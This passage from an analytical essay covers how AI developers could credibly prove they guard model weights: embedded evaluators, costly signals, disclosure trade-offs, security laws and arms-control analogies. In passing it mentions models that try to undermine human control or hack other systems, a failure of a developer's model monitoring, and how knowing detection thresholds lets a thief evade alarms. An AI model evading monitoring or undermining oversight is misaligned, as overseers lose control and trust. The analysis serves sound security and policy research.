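Hurel and colleagues then give each of these risks an indicative severity for each of six kinds of access, which range from asking a model questions to working with its internals or the computers it runs on. This lets a developer grant only the access a test needs, for a limited time. They also assign each safeguard to the developer, the evaluator or both, so that neither can assume the other has dealt with it. The ratings are expert judgements rather than measurements. The study leaves out government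 regulators, whose inspectors would matter most in any arrangement between states.

A security auditor rarely needs access to the weights, but it does need to know where they are, who can reach them and what the testers found. Its notes would be very useful to a thief. If the auditor is a small nonprofit, a spy agency might find its computers much easier to break into than the developer's.

Suppose, for illustration, that a developer has a 5% chance of having its weights stolen this year, that a thief has a 10% chance of stealing the auditor's notes, and that having the notes would double the chance of the weights being stolen. The audit then raises the overall chance of losing the weights from 5% to 5.5%. If it also leads the developer to fix flaws that lower that chance by more than half a percentage point, the audit makes the developer safer overall. A developer with poor defences will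 usually gain from an audit, while an extremely well-defended one has less to fix and more to lose from a leak.

The simplest precaution against leaks is to keep the auditors' notes in the building. Auditors can work on site using the company's devices, and different auditors can examine different parts so that nobody sees everything. Companies considering a merger already use *clean teams*, who see confidential material but take no part in decisions where knowing it would create a conflict of interest. However, a company that supplies an auditor's laptop may be able to watch the auditor's tests and prepare for them. Brundage and colleagues therefore want secure environments that prevent leaks without letting the company monitor the auditors' work.

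### Embedded evaluators since September 2026

On September 12, 2026, two months after the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to bring independent evaluators into the company. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, quickly made a similar promise. *Embedded evaluators* work inside a developer with access comparable to an employee's, so they can follow a model through training and talk to the people building it. Later that month, both companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which they pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

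So far, Anthropic has gone further. On October 15, it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR staff have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public. Its other evaluators have less access and weaker rights to publish.

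Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs doubts that six people can do the job. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, he predicts that they will spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. In his experience of security audits at large organisations, small teams find real problems where they have time to look and miss the rest. He sells security services, but his point about sampling is sound.

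Deep access can let an auditor test a company's public claims, but outsiders may still not see the evidence. In a separate project at Anthropic, METR studied internal data over about 11 weeks and interviewed staff to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. It concluded that Anthropic's public risk report understated the acceleration. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

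Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and would help other developers go faster. An audit of how Anthropic guards its weights would probably need even heavier redactions, because the details would help thieves. A friendly reader can take METR's word for the conclusion, but a hostile government would have only an American nonprofit's statement to rely on.

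Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that in September OpenAI published principles for assessors, one of which gives the company time to fix problems before the findings are published. This is sensible for security flaws, since publishing an unfixed flaw would help attackers. But a reader can't tell from a clean report whether the company was secure all along or fixed problems shortly before publication, unless the auditor also describes what it first found.

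OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Apollo Research is sending six people for four months to investigate whether models try to undermine human control over them, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). METR is to assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

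Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives unusually detailed terms for an unpaid six-week pilot starting in early December. Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves the staff, decides on requests for more access and can ask for redactions. Transluce will publicly list what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, so readers will know where some of the gaps are. It can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although those may be the company's most dangerous. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings.

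Critics think this falls short of what Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, complains that assessors have narrow scopes and can't read the company's internal messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). If an employee OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo Research's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but agrees that the programme doesn't meet Altman's pledge.

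A dispute in October makes the limits on conversation matter more. OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information, and two of them believe the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. Whoever is right, an engineer who knows about a forgotten copy of the weights may now hesitate to mention it to an assessor.

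These programmes will give only limited help to a competitor worried about capture. In ITPro's description, none of the four assignments at OpenAI is to find out whether someone could steal the weights. METR's work on monitoring is the most relevant to takeover, because OpenAI's monitoring was one of the things that failed in the summer. Evaluators already in the building could also watch an unannounced shutdown test and report the result without publishing anything a thief could use.

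## What makes a claim of good security believable?

Few developers have an audit that a suspicious competitor would trust, so most can offer only their own word. Economists call such an unsupported claim *cheap talk*, and by Fearon's logic, an insecure developer would make the same claim. Rosenstock (2023) argues in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* that AI developers' declarations of good conduct can't work as signals on their own. They are informative only if the companies that make them reliably behave better than those that don't.

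A *costly signal* is more persuasive, because a party without the claimed quality would find it too expensive to copy.

### When does a signal work?

Suppose a rival gains 40 units if a competitor believes the rival is secure and leaves it alone. The rival could invite outsiders whom the competitor trusts to watch a team of testers try to steal a dummy file from the rival's weight storage. This would cost a secure rival 5 units in fees and lost working time. An insecure rival would have to corrupt the testers or build a convincing fake storage system for them to attack, which would cost 60 units, more than the 40 it would gain.

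The secure rival ends up 35 units better off by holding the test, while the insecure one would end up 20 worse off and so doesn't try. A competitor that sees the test can conclude that the rival is secure. In general, a signal separates the two types when

cost to the secure type < benefit of being believed < cost to the insecure type.

The signal depends on the difference between the two costs, not their size. If the test cost both types 5, both would take it, and if it cost both types 60, neither would. A developer's boast about a huge security budget is therefore weak evidence of good security unless the listener knows why an insecure developer wouldn't spend the same.

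The signal doesn't have to separate secure rivals from insecure ones perfectly. The competitor in the opening example started out 50% confident that its rival was secure and needed to be only about 57% confident to hold off. If every secure rival sends the signal, the competitor can reach that level even when about three-quarters of insecure rivals fake it.

AI may make good security easier to fake. *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling* (2026) models a sender who can use AI to improve the work by which others judge it. The work distinguishes stronger senders from weaker ones only if producing the required quality costs a weaker sender at least as much as it would gain from being believed. AI help can lower that cost until both kinds of sender produce the same signal. In the example above, if AI cut the cost of a fake from 60 to 35, faking would leave an insecure rival 5 better off. AI can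 already write a polished security policy or fill in an auditor's questionnaire, so such documents deserve less weight than they used to.

A signal must also be harder to fake the more its audience relies on it. *Designing Signals for Deterrence* (2026) models a defender who has little at stake and can bluff. A believed bluff keeps the challenger away with probability *F*. If it fails, the defender bears the cost of the signal. Bluffing stops being worthwhile once that cost is at least *F*/(1 − *F*) times the value of what the defender protects. If that value is 40 and a believed bluff succeeds half the time, the cost must be at least 40. If it succeeds 80% of the time, the cost must be at least 160.

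### Four kinds of costly signal

*Decoding Intentions* (2023), by Imbrie, Daniels and Toner of CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, applies four kinds of costly signal to AI. The classification comes from Quek's *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (2020), which sorts signals by when the sender incurs the cost and whether the cost depends on what the sender does later. CSET's case studies cover military AI, democratic values and the release of language models, but the four kinds also apply to security.

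| Kind of signal | When the sender pays | Does the cost depend on later conduct? | Example from security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later | Yes, the sender pays only if it breaks its word | A public promise to stop training if testers reach the weights |
| Sunk costs | Now | No | A purpose-built facility with shielded rooms |
| Installment costs | Later | No | Years of slower research because staff can use the weights only under supervision |
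| Reducible costs | Now | Yes, the sender can recover some of the cost | A deposit that a third party returns if the weights stay safe |

Tying hands works only if someone would notice a broken promise and punish it. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish their leaders for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary. Customers and investors have more reason to punish a developer that breaks a promise about security, because they would also suffer from a theft. But they usually can't see whether the developer has kept its promise.

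A purpose-built facility is easier to see, but the competitor also needs to know who paid for it. CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* warns that companies may think about costs differently from governments. A billion-dollar building may be a real sacrifice for a company but a minor expense for a state, so it is a weaker signal of the company's priorities if the state paid.

Most real signals combine several kinds of cost. Quek's example is an American nuclear base abroad, where construction is a sunk cost and maintenance an installment cost. A secure data centre likewise has to be built, and then needs guards, staff checks and supervised access every year. The delays these cause may be more convincing than the building itself, since a company in a race can raise money more easily than it can make up lost time.

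A developer that accepts delays now can stop later. Quek notes that if others doubt a sender will keep bearing such costs, it may also need to tie its hands. *Decoding Intentions* treats Anthropic's early decision to hold back its Claude model until another company had a comparable product as an installment cost. An Effective Altruism Forum post, *What could be more topical on the EAF*, later accused Anthropic's leaders of giving investors and staff the impression that the company would not push the frontier of AI, then releasing models that did. People disagree about whether Anthropic ever made a firm promise. Either way, Anthropic gave something up by delaying then, but that didn't commit it to further delays.

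Quek also tested the four kinds of signal in experiments with 1,707 American adults in 2017. Participants read about a fictional country that threatened war over territory, and the signal cost it 0, 2 or 10 on a scale where 10 was extremely costly. They judged how likely the country was to carry out the threat. Sunk, tied-hands and installment costs were more convincing than a free signal at 10 but not at 2, while reducible costs were more convincing even at 2.

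The experiments tested threats rather than reassurance, and the participants were members of the public, so officials judging a rival's security might respond differently. If the result also holds for officials, a developer's modest gesture may persuade nobody unless the developer can recover the cost by keeping its AI safe.

The deposit in the table does this, and we can calculate its size from the opening example. A secure rival with a 5% chance of losing its AI expects to lose 5% of the deposit, and an insecure one with a 30% chance expects to lose 30%. If being believed is worth 40 units, only the secure rival gains by posting a deposit between about 133 and 800 units. If only a quarter of losses were discovered, the range would be about 533 to 3,200 units.

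A deposit gives the developer a new reason to hide a theft. It also can't reveal that the developer is wrong about its own defences, whereas a good test might.

### Spending that protects as well as persuades

A pure signal changes only beliefs. In the economist Michael Spence's model of education, which Quek cites, able workers find studying easier, so employers can use a degree to identify them even though studying doesn't make workers more productive.

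Spending on defences does more than signal good security, because it also makes the weights harder to steal. If an insecure rival copies the signal by building the same facility and running it properly, it becomes secure. A competitor assessing it hasn't been fooled, and may be glad that the rival had a reason to copy the signal.

A competitor judging a developer's security should worry about how much a convincing fake would cost, which may be much less than the real defences. For example, a developer could build an impressive facility but leave a backup copy of the weights on a poorly guarded server elsewhere. The competitor would learn more from evidence of a complete search for such copies than from the building, even though the building cost more, because the search is much less visible and easier to skip.

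Spending that a developer would have done anyway is better evidence of security than of good intentions. Patell and Guest point out that research on making AI follow its stated rules may be weak evidence that a country would use AI with restraint, because developers and governments already want their models to follow rules. But guarding model weights makes them just as hard to steal whether a company does it only to protect its profits or to reassure a foreign government.

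Motive still helps predict how long the protection will last. A company that cares only about profit may stop guarding an old model once it has a better one to sell, even though the old model could be dangerous if someone removed its safeguards.

An expensive action also tends to be better evidence of a developer's effort than of its competence. OpenAI's 11-day pause in training its most capable models was expensive, so it was good evidence that the company took its security problems seriously. But it paused because its controls had failed. The pause could reassure a competitor worried about OpenAI's intentions, but a competitor worried about a takeover also learned of a serious weakness. The best signals of security are easy for a developer to give only if its defences work, as with the test of the dummy file.

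### Is silence an admission?

A competitor might assume that any rival with good security would prove it, so a rival that offers no proof must have poor security. Economists have studied this argument since Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) showed that people can infer bad news from silence even when disclosure is voluntary.

Suppose four developers have chances of capture of 5%, 15%, 25% and 35%, and each has unforgeable proof of its own figure. If all four stay silent, the competitor assumes the average, 20%, for each.

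The 5% developer can show that it is better than the 20% average, so it publishes its proof. The three silent developers now average 25%, which gives the 15% developer a reason to publish. The remaining two average 30%, so the 25% developer publishes too. Only the worst developer is still silent, and the competitor can infer from its silence that it is the worst.

This argument, known as *unravelling*, assumes that disclosure is free and that the competitor knows each developer has proof. *Discretionary Disclosure* (Verrecchia, 1983) showed that it can break down when disclosure is costly, because a sender with fairly good news may prefer to stay silent. *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) found that the same can happen when the audience isn't sure that the sender has any news.

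An AI developer may never have tested its defences against a strong attacker, so it may have no proof to publish. If it does have proof, the details might help a thief. A secure developer therefore has a good reason to stay silent, and an insecure one can give the same reason.

Suppose half of secure rivals publish proof, the other half stay silent for security reasons, and no insecure rival can produce proof. A competitor that initially thought a rival was 50% likely to be secure should lower that estimate to 33% if the rival stays silent. If 90% of secure rivals stay silent, it should lower the estimate only to 47%, so it learns almost nothing from the silence. In both cases the competitor in the opening example would still attack, even if the rival was secure and had an excellent reason to stay silent.

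The excuse that disclosure would help thieves is more convincing for some facts than for others. A map of where the weights are would plainly help a thief. The date of the last outside test and the type of attacker the testers imitated would probably help much less, so silence about those is more suspicious. OpenAI and Anthropic would also have trouble claiming they had nothing to disclose, because the Financial Times report in December referred to security assessments of both companies.

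### Is security easier to prove than restraint?

In some ways, a rival can prove its security more easily than its good intentions. One obstacle to proving intentions is what Patell and Guest call the *power shift problem*. The United States might gain so much power from AI that the consequences that restrain it today would no longer do so.

Sunk costs are almost useless for proving restraint because an aggressive government gains more from being believed than a restrained one does. Suppose the United States would lose 40 units in a preventive war, and dominating its adversaries later would be worth 100 to an aggressive government and nothing to a restrained one. The restrained government would accept a loss of up to 40 to send a signal that prevented the war. The aggressive government would accept up to 140, because it would avoid the war and could dominate later. The restrained government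 would therefore refuse to send any signal that the aggressive one would refuse to send.

This obstacle mostly disappears when the competitor fears capture. An insecure developer usually doesn't want anyone to steal its AI, so if the competitor believes its claim of good security, the developer gains roughly what a secure one would, which is being left alone. A signal can then distinguish the two as long as it is harder for the insecure developer to send. The exception is a developer that plans to let an ally take the weights, but then the problem is its intentions.

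The power shift still matters because states will try harder to steal AI as it becomes more powerful, so defences that were convincing one year may not be the next. A deposit could also become too small to matter. Patell and Guest raise a similar concern about assets that a country places with a third party as a guarantee, and suggest increasing the amount as the country's economy grows.

Their *type shift problem*, that a sender's aims may change after it sends a signal, applies fully to security. Under their model, an adversary should hold off only if the chance that a restrained state turns aggressive is no more than the adversary's losses from war divided by its losses if the state turned aggressive. A similar threshold applies to a rival whose defences may weaken. Suppose the competitor has perfect proof that its rival's chance of capture is 5%, but fears that it will soon rise to 30%.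 With the losses in the opening example, the competitor would still attack if it thought the rise was more than about 43% likely.

Security can also deteriorate unintentionally, such as when a good engineer leaves or the developer rushes to open a new data centre. But inspectors can check whether an access list is still short much more easily than whether a president's intentions are still peaceful.

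Many small checks may make a developer's claim of good security more believable than one large demonstration would. Patell and Guest make a similar point about diplomacy, which can repeatedly renew an adversary's confidence. They also note that a commitment to restraint might only have to last until the strategic situation changes. Similarly, a commitment to guard a model might only have to last until the model is no longer worth stealing.

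### Can the law tie a developer's hands?

A law can make it harder for a developer to break a promise about its security and riskier to make a false claim about it. Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to provide adequate cybersecurity for the models and their physical infrastructure. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine these developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

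The Code of Practice that accompanies the Act describes one way to comply. CSET calls the Code a voluntary tool, but a developer that doesn't sign it must still obey the Act. According to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, the Code covers theft, unauthorised access and insider risks throughout a model's life. ALLAI (2025), a Dutch organisation that works on responsible AI, explains that the security measures a developer needs depend on a "Security Goal" it sets itself. A competitor that hears a rival has complied with the Code still has to find out what goal the rival chose.

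The EU's regulator, the AI Office, sees much more than the public does. Developers that sign the Code must send the office a safety and security report before they put a model on the market, and must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days, according to the law firm BCLP. The public gets high-level summaries when needed to reduce risks, and some models are exempt, according to ArtificialIntelligenceAct.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. The safety and security report may also come too late for a competitor worried about theft, because a model can be worth stealing long before it reaches the market.

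California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework that describes, among other things, how they protect unreleased weights from outsiders and insiders. They can redact details to protect their security, but they must follow the framework and may not make materially false or misleading statements about whether they do. The penalty is up to $1 million per violation.

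SB 53 doesn't set a minimum level of security, so a developer could comply by describing modest defences and maintaining them. It also requires developers to report a theft of weights to the state as a critical safety incident only if the theft results in death or injury. That duty might not apply if a foreign intelligence service secretly copied a model and kept it for later.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). The act also relies mainly on published frameworks and incident reports, and it allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

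These fines seem too small to deter a developer from lying if a lie could prevent an attack. If the authorities catch one false claim in ten, SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million adds only $100,000 to the expected cost of lying, and the law's main duties apply only to companies with annual revenue above $500 million. The EU's fines can be larger. A developer with €20 billion in turnover could be fined €600 million, or an expected €60 million at the same rate of detection.

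Even a small fine may discourage false claims, because an investigation can force a company to hand over documents, and engineers may refuse to sign a statement that could get them into legal trouble. Since these laws make specific claims riskier to invent, such claims deserve more weight than claims that carry no legal risk. But both secure and insecure developers must publish frameworks, so a competitor can't tell them apart by checking whether a framework exists.

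A foreign government also has to believe that the regulator would enforce the law. Chinese officials may doubt that California or New York would punish an American company for misleading China. They might trust a European regulator somewhat more, but they would still see only the public summaries.

### Promises that developers can withdraw

In 2023, fifteen companies voluntarily pledged to the White House that they would invest in cybersecurity and protection against insider threats. Seven leading developers signed in July and eight more companies in September, according to Akin Gump's *White House Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional AI Companies* (2023). Since every leading American developer could sign without proving anything, a signature didn't help outsiders tell which of them was secure. Almost two years later, Thiergart was still describing developers that sometimes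 kept weights on researchers' laptops.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and leaders of six technology companies signed in September 2026, is more specific. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* describes four layers of control. Each company is to monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor or evaluator, and make an independent board committee responsible for the process. The controls are partly meant to stop models from hacking into other systems, which is relevant to the summer's incidents. But as IANS describes them, none of the layers specifically covers theft of the weights.

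Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the Accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it "morally binding". It constrains the companies a little, because their leaders signed in public and a scandal would embarrass them. A board committee might also keep asking questions after the publicity fades. But a company that quietly did less than it promised would pay no fine, and competitors might never find out. The Accord leaves open turning its steps into law, which would make them harder to abandon.

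US government testing of new models is voluntary too. An executive order that Trump signed in June lets developers give the government access to their most powerful models for up to 30 days before release, according to NDTV's *Trump Signs Order Giving Government Access To AI Models Before Release*. Officials could use that time to learn what a model can do, but questioning it wouldn't tell them how easily someone could steal it.

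A developer can abandon a stronger promise, as Anthropic did with its pledge to pause development. Earlier versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards, including security. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company dropped that pledge in February 2026 and said it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

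There is a reasonable argument for the change, because if Anthropic paused alone, a less careful developer might overtake it and the world might be no safer. Anthropic also changed its policy openly, while a company that had never made such a pledge had nothing to withdraw. A competitor that treated the withdrawal as proof of bad security would discourage other developers from making pledges at all.

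The old pledge was a valuable signal because pausing would have been a major sacrifice when rivals were close behind. The new policy removes the obligation in that situation. An insecure developer could make the new promise at much less risk than the old one, so a competitor should give it less weight.

A developer could make its pledges more credible by promising long notice, such as a year, before withdrawing them. A competitor would then have time to look for other evidence or negotiate. But if the competitor expected the developer's defences to weaken when the notice ran out, it would also have a deadline for attacking.

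## When does disclosure help attackers more than it reassures rivals?

A developer that wants to convince a rival it is secure has to disclose evidence, and a thief may see that evidence too. Designers of ciphers and, later, computer systems have argued about this problem since the nineteenth century, and most of them now favour more openness than a company worried about theft would. Their reasons are sound for software, but only some apply to a facility that stores model weights.

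### Why security researchers distrust secrecy

In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that an enemy should be able to capture a military cipher system without causing trouble. This is now known as *Kerckhoffs's principle*. In modern practice, only the key has to stay secret. An army can change a leaked key in minutes, but changing the whole system could take years.

Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of “Security by Obscurity”*, describe how a broad consensus formed in computer security against relying on *security by obscurity*, which means protecting a system by hiding how it works. They concede that hiding a good design can help a little, because an attacker first has to work out what it is. But they object to using secrecy as the main defence, because it leaves flaws in place, gives the owner false confidence, and keeps away the outsiders who would have found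 those flaws.

Researchers call the benefit of outside scrutiny "many eyes". Companies pay strangers to report flaws. A longer version of the paper describes how NIST, the American standards institute, runs public competitions for new encryption methods. Every entrant must publish its full design so that anyone can try to break it. Companies then use the tested methods even in products where they keep the rest of the design secret.

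An AI developer could do the same. It loses almost nothing by naming the public encryption method that protects its weights. If it thought the name alone would endanger the weights, a competitor would have good reason to worry. Hall and colleagues also want designers to state which threats a system does not protect against. That would help a competitor judge whether a claim of "SL3" covers insiders.

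Even these researchers rarely publish everything at once. Under *coordinated disclosure*, whoever finds a flaw tells the software's maker privately and publishes after a delay, to give the maker time to fix it.

### Why a data centre is different

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, warn against assuming that lessons from disclosing software flaws carry over to AI. Their paper is about publishing AI research, but the framework also applies to security disclosures. Publication tends to help defenders when attackers would soon have learned the same information anyway and when defenders can act on it quickly. Software flaws often meet both conditions. Programmers can usually write a fix within weeks and send it to everyone.

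Publishing details of a data centre's security can help far fewer defenders than publishing a flaw in a web browser, where millions of people get the repair. The layout of one company's weight storage is useful to that company's staff, who already know it, and to anyone who wants to steal the weights.

The number of attempts an attacker gets also matters. According to *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, by the legal scholar Peter Swire, secrecy works better against a first attack on an unusual target than against attackers who can probe repeatedly and learn each time. A hacker can buy a commercial firewall and attack it at home a thousand times. A spy carrying a hidden device past a data centre's guards may get one attempt, so not knowing what is inside is a serious handicap. Secrecy protects the developer's public website much less, because strangers can probe it all day.

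Some weaknesses also take years to fix. If a developer admits that its building lacks shielding against stray radio signals, attackers may be able to exploit that weakness until the developer opens a new building. Disclosure does less harm when attackers already know about the weakness. For example, Thiergart and colleagues have published their concerns about the memory protection in Nvidia's chips, so a developer that confirms it uses those chips reveals little to an attacker who has read their work.

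The intended reader of a disclosure may also be the most likely attacker, as when an American developer tries to reassure the Chinese government. Shevlane and Dafoe argue that publication most helps attackers who are skilled enough to use the knowledge but not to discover it themselves. A leading spy agency may already know much of what a developer would disclose, while a skilled criminal group may not. Publishing the information could therefore do more harm than sharing it with one capable government.

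The developer and the competitor also judge the harm from a disclosure differently. A disclosure that helps only the competitor's spies doesn't worry the competitor, but it should worry the developer. So the developer may reasonably refuse to share something the competitor sincerely considers harmless.

### How much can a secure developer afford to leak?

In the opening example, a secure rival had a 5% chance of losing its AI to a hostile party, and the competitor preferred to attack once that chance passed about 16%. Suppose a disclosure convinces the competitor that the rival is secure but helps thieves enough to raise the chance to 8%. The competitor's expected loss from leaving the rival alone rises from 19.5 units to 25.2, still well below the 40 it would lose by attacking. If the disclosure raises the chance to 17%, the expected loss is 42.3, so the competitor attacks even though it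 believes the disclosure.

Keeping a secure rival's risk below 16% isn't quite enough, because the competitor will rarely be fully convinced that the rival is secure. Before any leak, the competitor needed to be at least about 57% confident of this to hold off. If disclosure raises a secure rival's risk to 8% while an insecure one's stays at 30%, the competitor needs to be about 65% confident. If the secure rival's risk rises to 12%, the competitor needs to be about 79% confident. A disclosure that helps thieves therefore has to be more persuasive than a harmless one to achieve the same result.

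Nobody can measure a rise of three percentage points in the chance of theft, but a developer can at least rank the items it might disclose by how much a rival would learn from each and how much each would help an attacker.

| Disclosure | What it tells a rival | What it gives an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Goals and standards | Which attackers the developer wants to stop, and which copies of the model it protects | Little, beyond a hint about which attackers it has not planned for |
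| Architecture, or how the defences fit together | Whether a single failure would expose the weights | A map that could save months of exploration |
| Test results | How the defences held up, against whom and when | Little if they give only outcomes; a route in if they include the methods |
| Unfixed weaknesses | How bad things are now, and that the developer looks for flaws | A way in until the developer closes it |
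| Detection methods | Whether anyone would notice a theft or takeover | A list of what to avoid setting off |
| Locations and staff | The scale of the effort, and where to send inspectors | Buildings to raid or bomb, and people to bribe or threaten |

Test results are probably the best thing to disclose. A developer could say that in May, testers who started with an administrator's password tried ten times to steal a dummy file and failed each time. A competitor would learn a lot about the developer's security from this, while a thief would learn mainly that stealing from the developer is hard.

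A developer can apply Kerckhoffs's principle to its security architecture by asking whether each part would still work if an attacker knew about it. A hardware limit on how fast data can leave the building passes this test. The developer should fix any part that fails, such as a backup server that is safe only because nobody has heard of it, before disclosing anything. Attackers can learn where to concentrate from even a sound design, so there is still a case for leaving out the details.

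Secrecy is most justified for detection methods. In a comment on Adam Shostack's blog, Swire called surveillance the one clear area where everything depends on keeping sources and methods secret. If an alarm sounds when someone copies ten gigabytes in an hour, a thief who knows the threshold will copy nine. Instead of revealing such details, the developer can report how well its detection works, for example that its staff noticed eight of the last ten test intrusions and took a median of 20 minutes to do so.

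Unfixed weaknesses are the most dangerous to disclose. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* found that immediate full disclosure of software flaws did not change the total volume of attacks but made them come earlier. An ordinary company might be able to tolerate earlier attacks, but a developer guarding model weights could lose everything it is protecting in a single attack.

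The location of a large data centre is less sensitive than it sounds, since satellites can already see it. Which room holds the weights and who can open it are more sensitive. The developer can disclose the size of its security team without naming its members, so a spy doesn't learn whom to approach.

### Coe and Vaynman's model

Arms control negotiators have faced a similar problem for a century. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) starts from a puzzle like Fearon's about war. Arms races are expensive, so two states should both prefer a deal that gives them the same result for less money, yet they rarely make one. The usual explanation is that each fears the other will cheat in secret, but a state could remove that fear by letting inspectors go anywhere. The paper argues that states refuse because inspectors would learn more than whether the state is cheating.

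In their model, state B can secretly arm. State A can respond with its own arms build-up or a preventive attack, or offer B a reward for not arming. If we leave out the discounting of future gains, B keeps the deal when

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × *S* ≥ λ*G* − *k*

λ is the chance that one period of secret work produces the weapon, and *k* is what the work costs. *G* is how much better off B would be with the weapon than if A caught and punished B. *S* is the largest reward A is willing to pay. B loses the reward if the weapon appears or if monitoring catches the work first, which happens with probability τ.

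With invented values of 20 for *S*, 100 for *G*, 1 for *k* and 10% for λ, monitoring has to catch cheating at least 39% of the time. If B could work faster, so that λ was 15%, the minimum would rise to 65%. Coe and Vaynman call this minimum the *transparency requirement*.

Monitoring also has a maximum, the *security requirement*, beyond which A learns so much about B's weak points that A will prefer to exploit them rather than keep the deal. A deal is possible only when the minimum is below the maximum. In the model, if inspections revealed only whether B was cheating, there would be no maximum and the two states could always reach a deal, however tempting cheating was.

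The opening example can fail the security requirement too. Suppose inspections convince the competitor that its rival has only an 8% chance of losing its AI, so the competitor expects to lose 25.2 units by leaving the rival alone. But the inspectors also learn which cables and cooling pumps to destroy, so the competitor's loss from preemptive sabotage falls to 25 units, down from 40. Sabotage is now slightly better for the competitor, so the disclosure causes the attack it was supposed to prevent, even though the competitor believed the evidence and no thief read it.

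Coe and Vaynman's model fits AI security imperfectly. Its inspectors look for something the monitored state has chosen to do, whereas an AI developer may have weaknesses it doesn't know about. In the model, leaked information helps only the monitoring state, but an AI developer also has to worry about a third party stealing the monitor's notes.

### Iraq, battleships and missiles

Coe and Vaynman test their model on three periods that together account for almost 40% of the world's arming over the past two centuries. They chose the cases themselves, so the cases can't show how often the trade-off prevents a deal, but they do show that it operates in very different conditions.

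Iraq had suspended its programmes to build weapons of mass destruction by 1996, but it kept obstructing inspectors. Coe and Vaynman argue that Saddam Hussein was protecting himself. Inspectors wanted to search the palaces where he lived and question the Special Security Office, which was responsible for both hiding weapons work and guarding him. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams, and the United States was supporting attempts to overthrow him. Senior American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons, and in 2003 the United States invaded.

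Others have explained Iraq's behaviour as an attempt to keep Iran guessing, though Coe and Vaynman say the evidence contradicts this. If they are right, Iraq is a case where treating a refusal to disclose as an admission did serious harm.

Between the world wars, the great powers agreed to limit large warships but not armies or air forces. Battleships took years to build, usually in the open, so spies and newspapers could count them without inspecting shipyards. Aircraft were harder to monitor because a factory that made airliners could switch to bombers. France insisted on inspections, but Britain refused, partly because they would have shown how low its military stocks had fallen. The navy minister worried about revealing the "bareness of the cupboard", which might have led France to doubt Britain's promise to defend it.

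Britain's refusal, unlike Iraq's, hid a weakness. Acton (2012) similarly points out in *Transparency and Strategic Stability* that supporters of nuclear openness rarely ask whether it could undermine deterrence. An AI developer that is honest about its poor defences may invite the theft that its competitors fear.

Cold War talks on an arms freeze failed in 1964, but the later SALT I talks succeeded after satellites let each side count the other's missiles. Satellites could miss mobile missiles, so the treaty on intermediate-range missiles needed inspections. The United States first proposed letting inspectors go anywhere at any time, then realised that Soviet inspectors would get the same access to its own most sensitive factories.

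The United States and the Soviet Union settled on something narrower. The American side devised a sensor for a missile factory that could tell whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones. Soviet leaders also decided that their generals' objections had more to do with hiding incompetence than with protecting military strength. An AI company's board might ask whether its own security team objects to disclosure for similar reasons, since some details are kept secret because they would help a thief and others because they are embarrassing.

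### When better monitoring is also better spying

Vaynman (2021) finds in *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* that only some new technologies ease the trade-off by letting inspectors learn more while intruding less. She expects AI to make arms agreements less likely, but small satellites to make them more likely, because satellites watch from outside and reveal little that states couldn't already find out.

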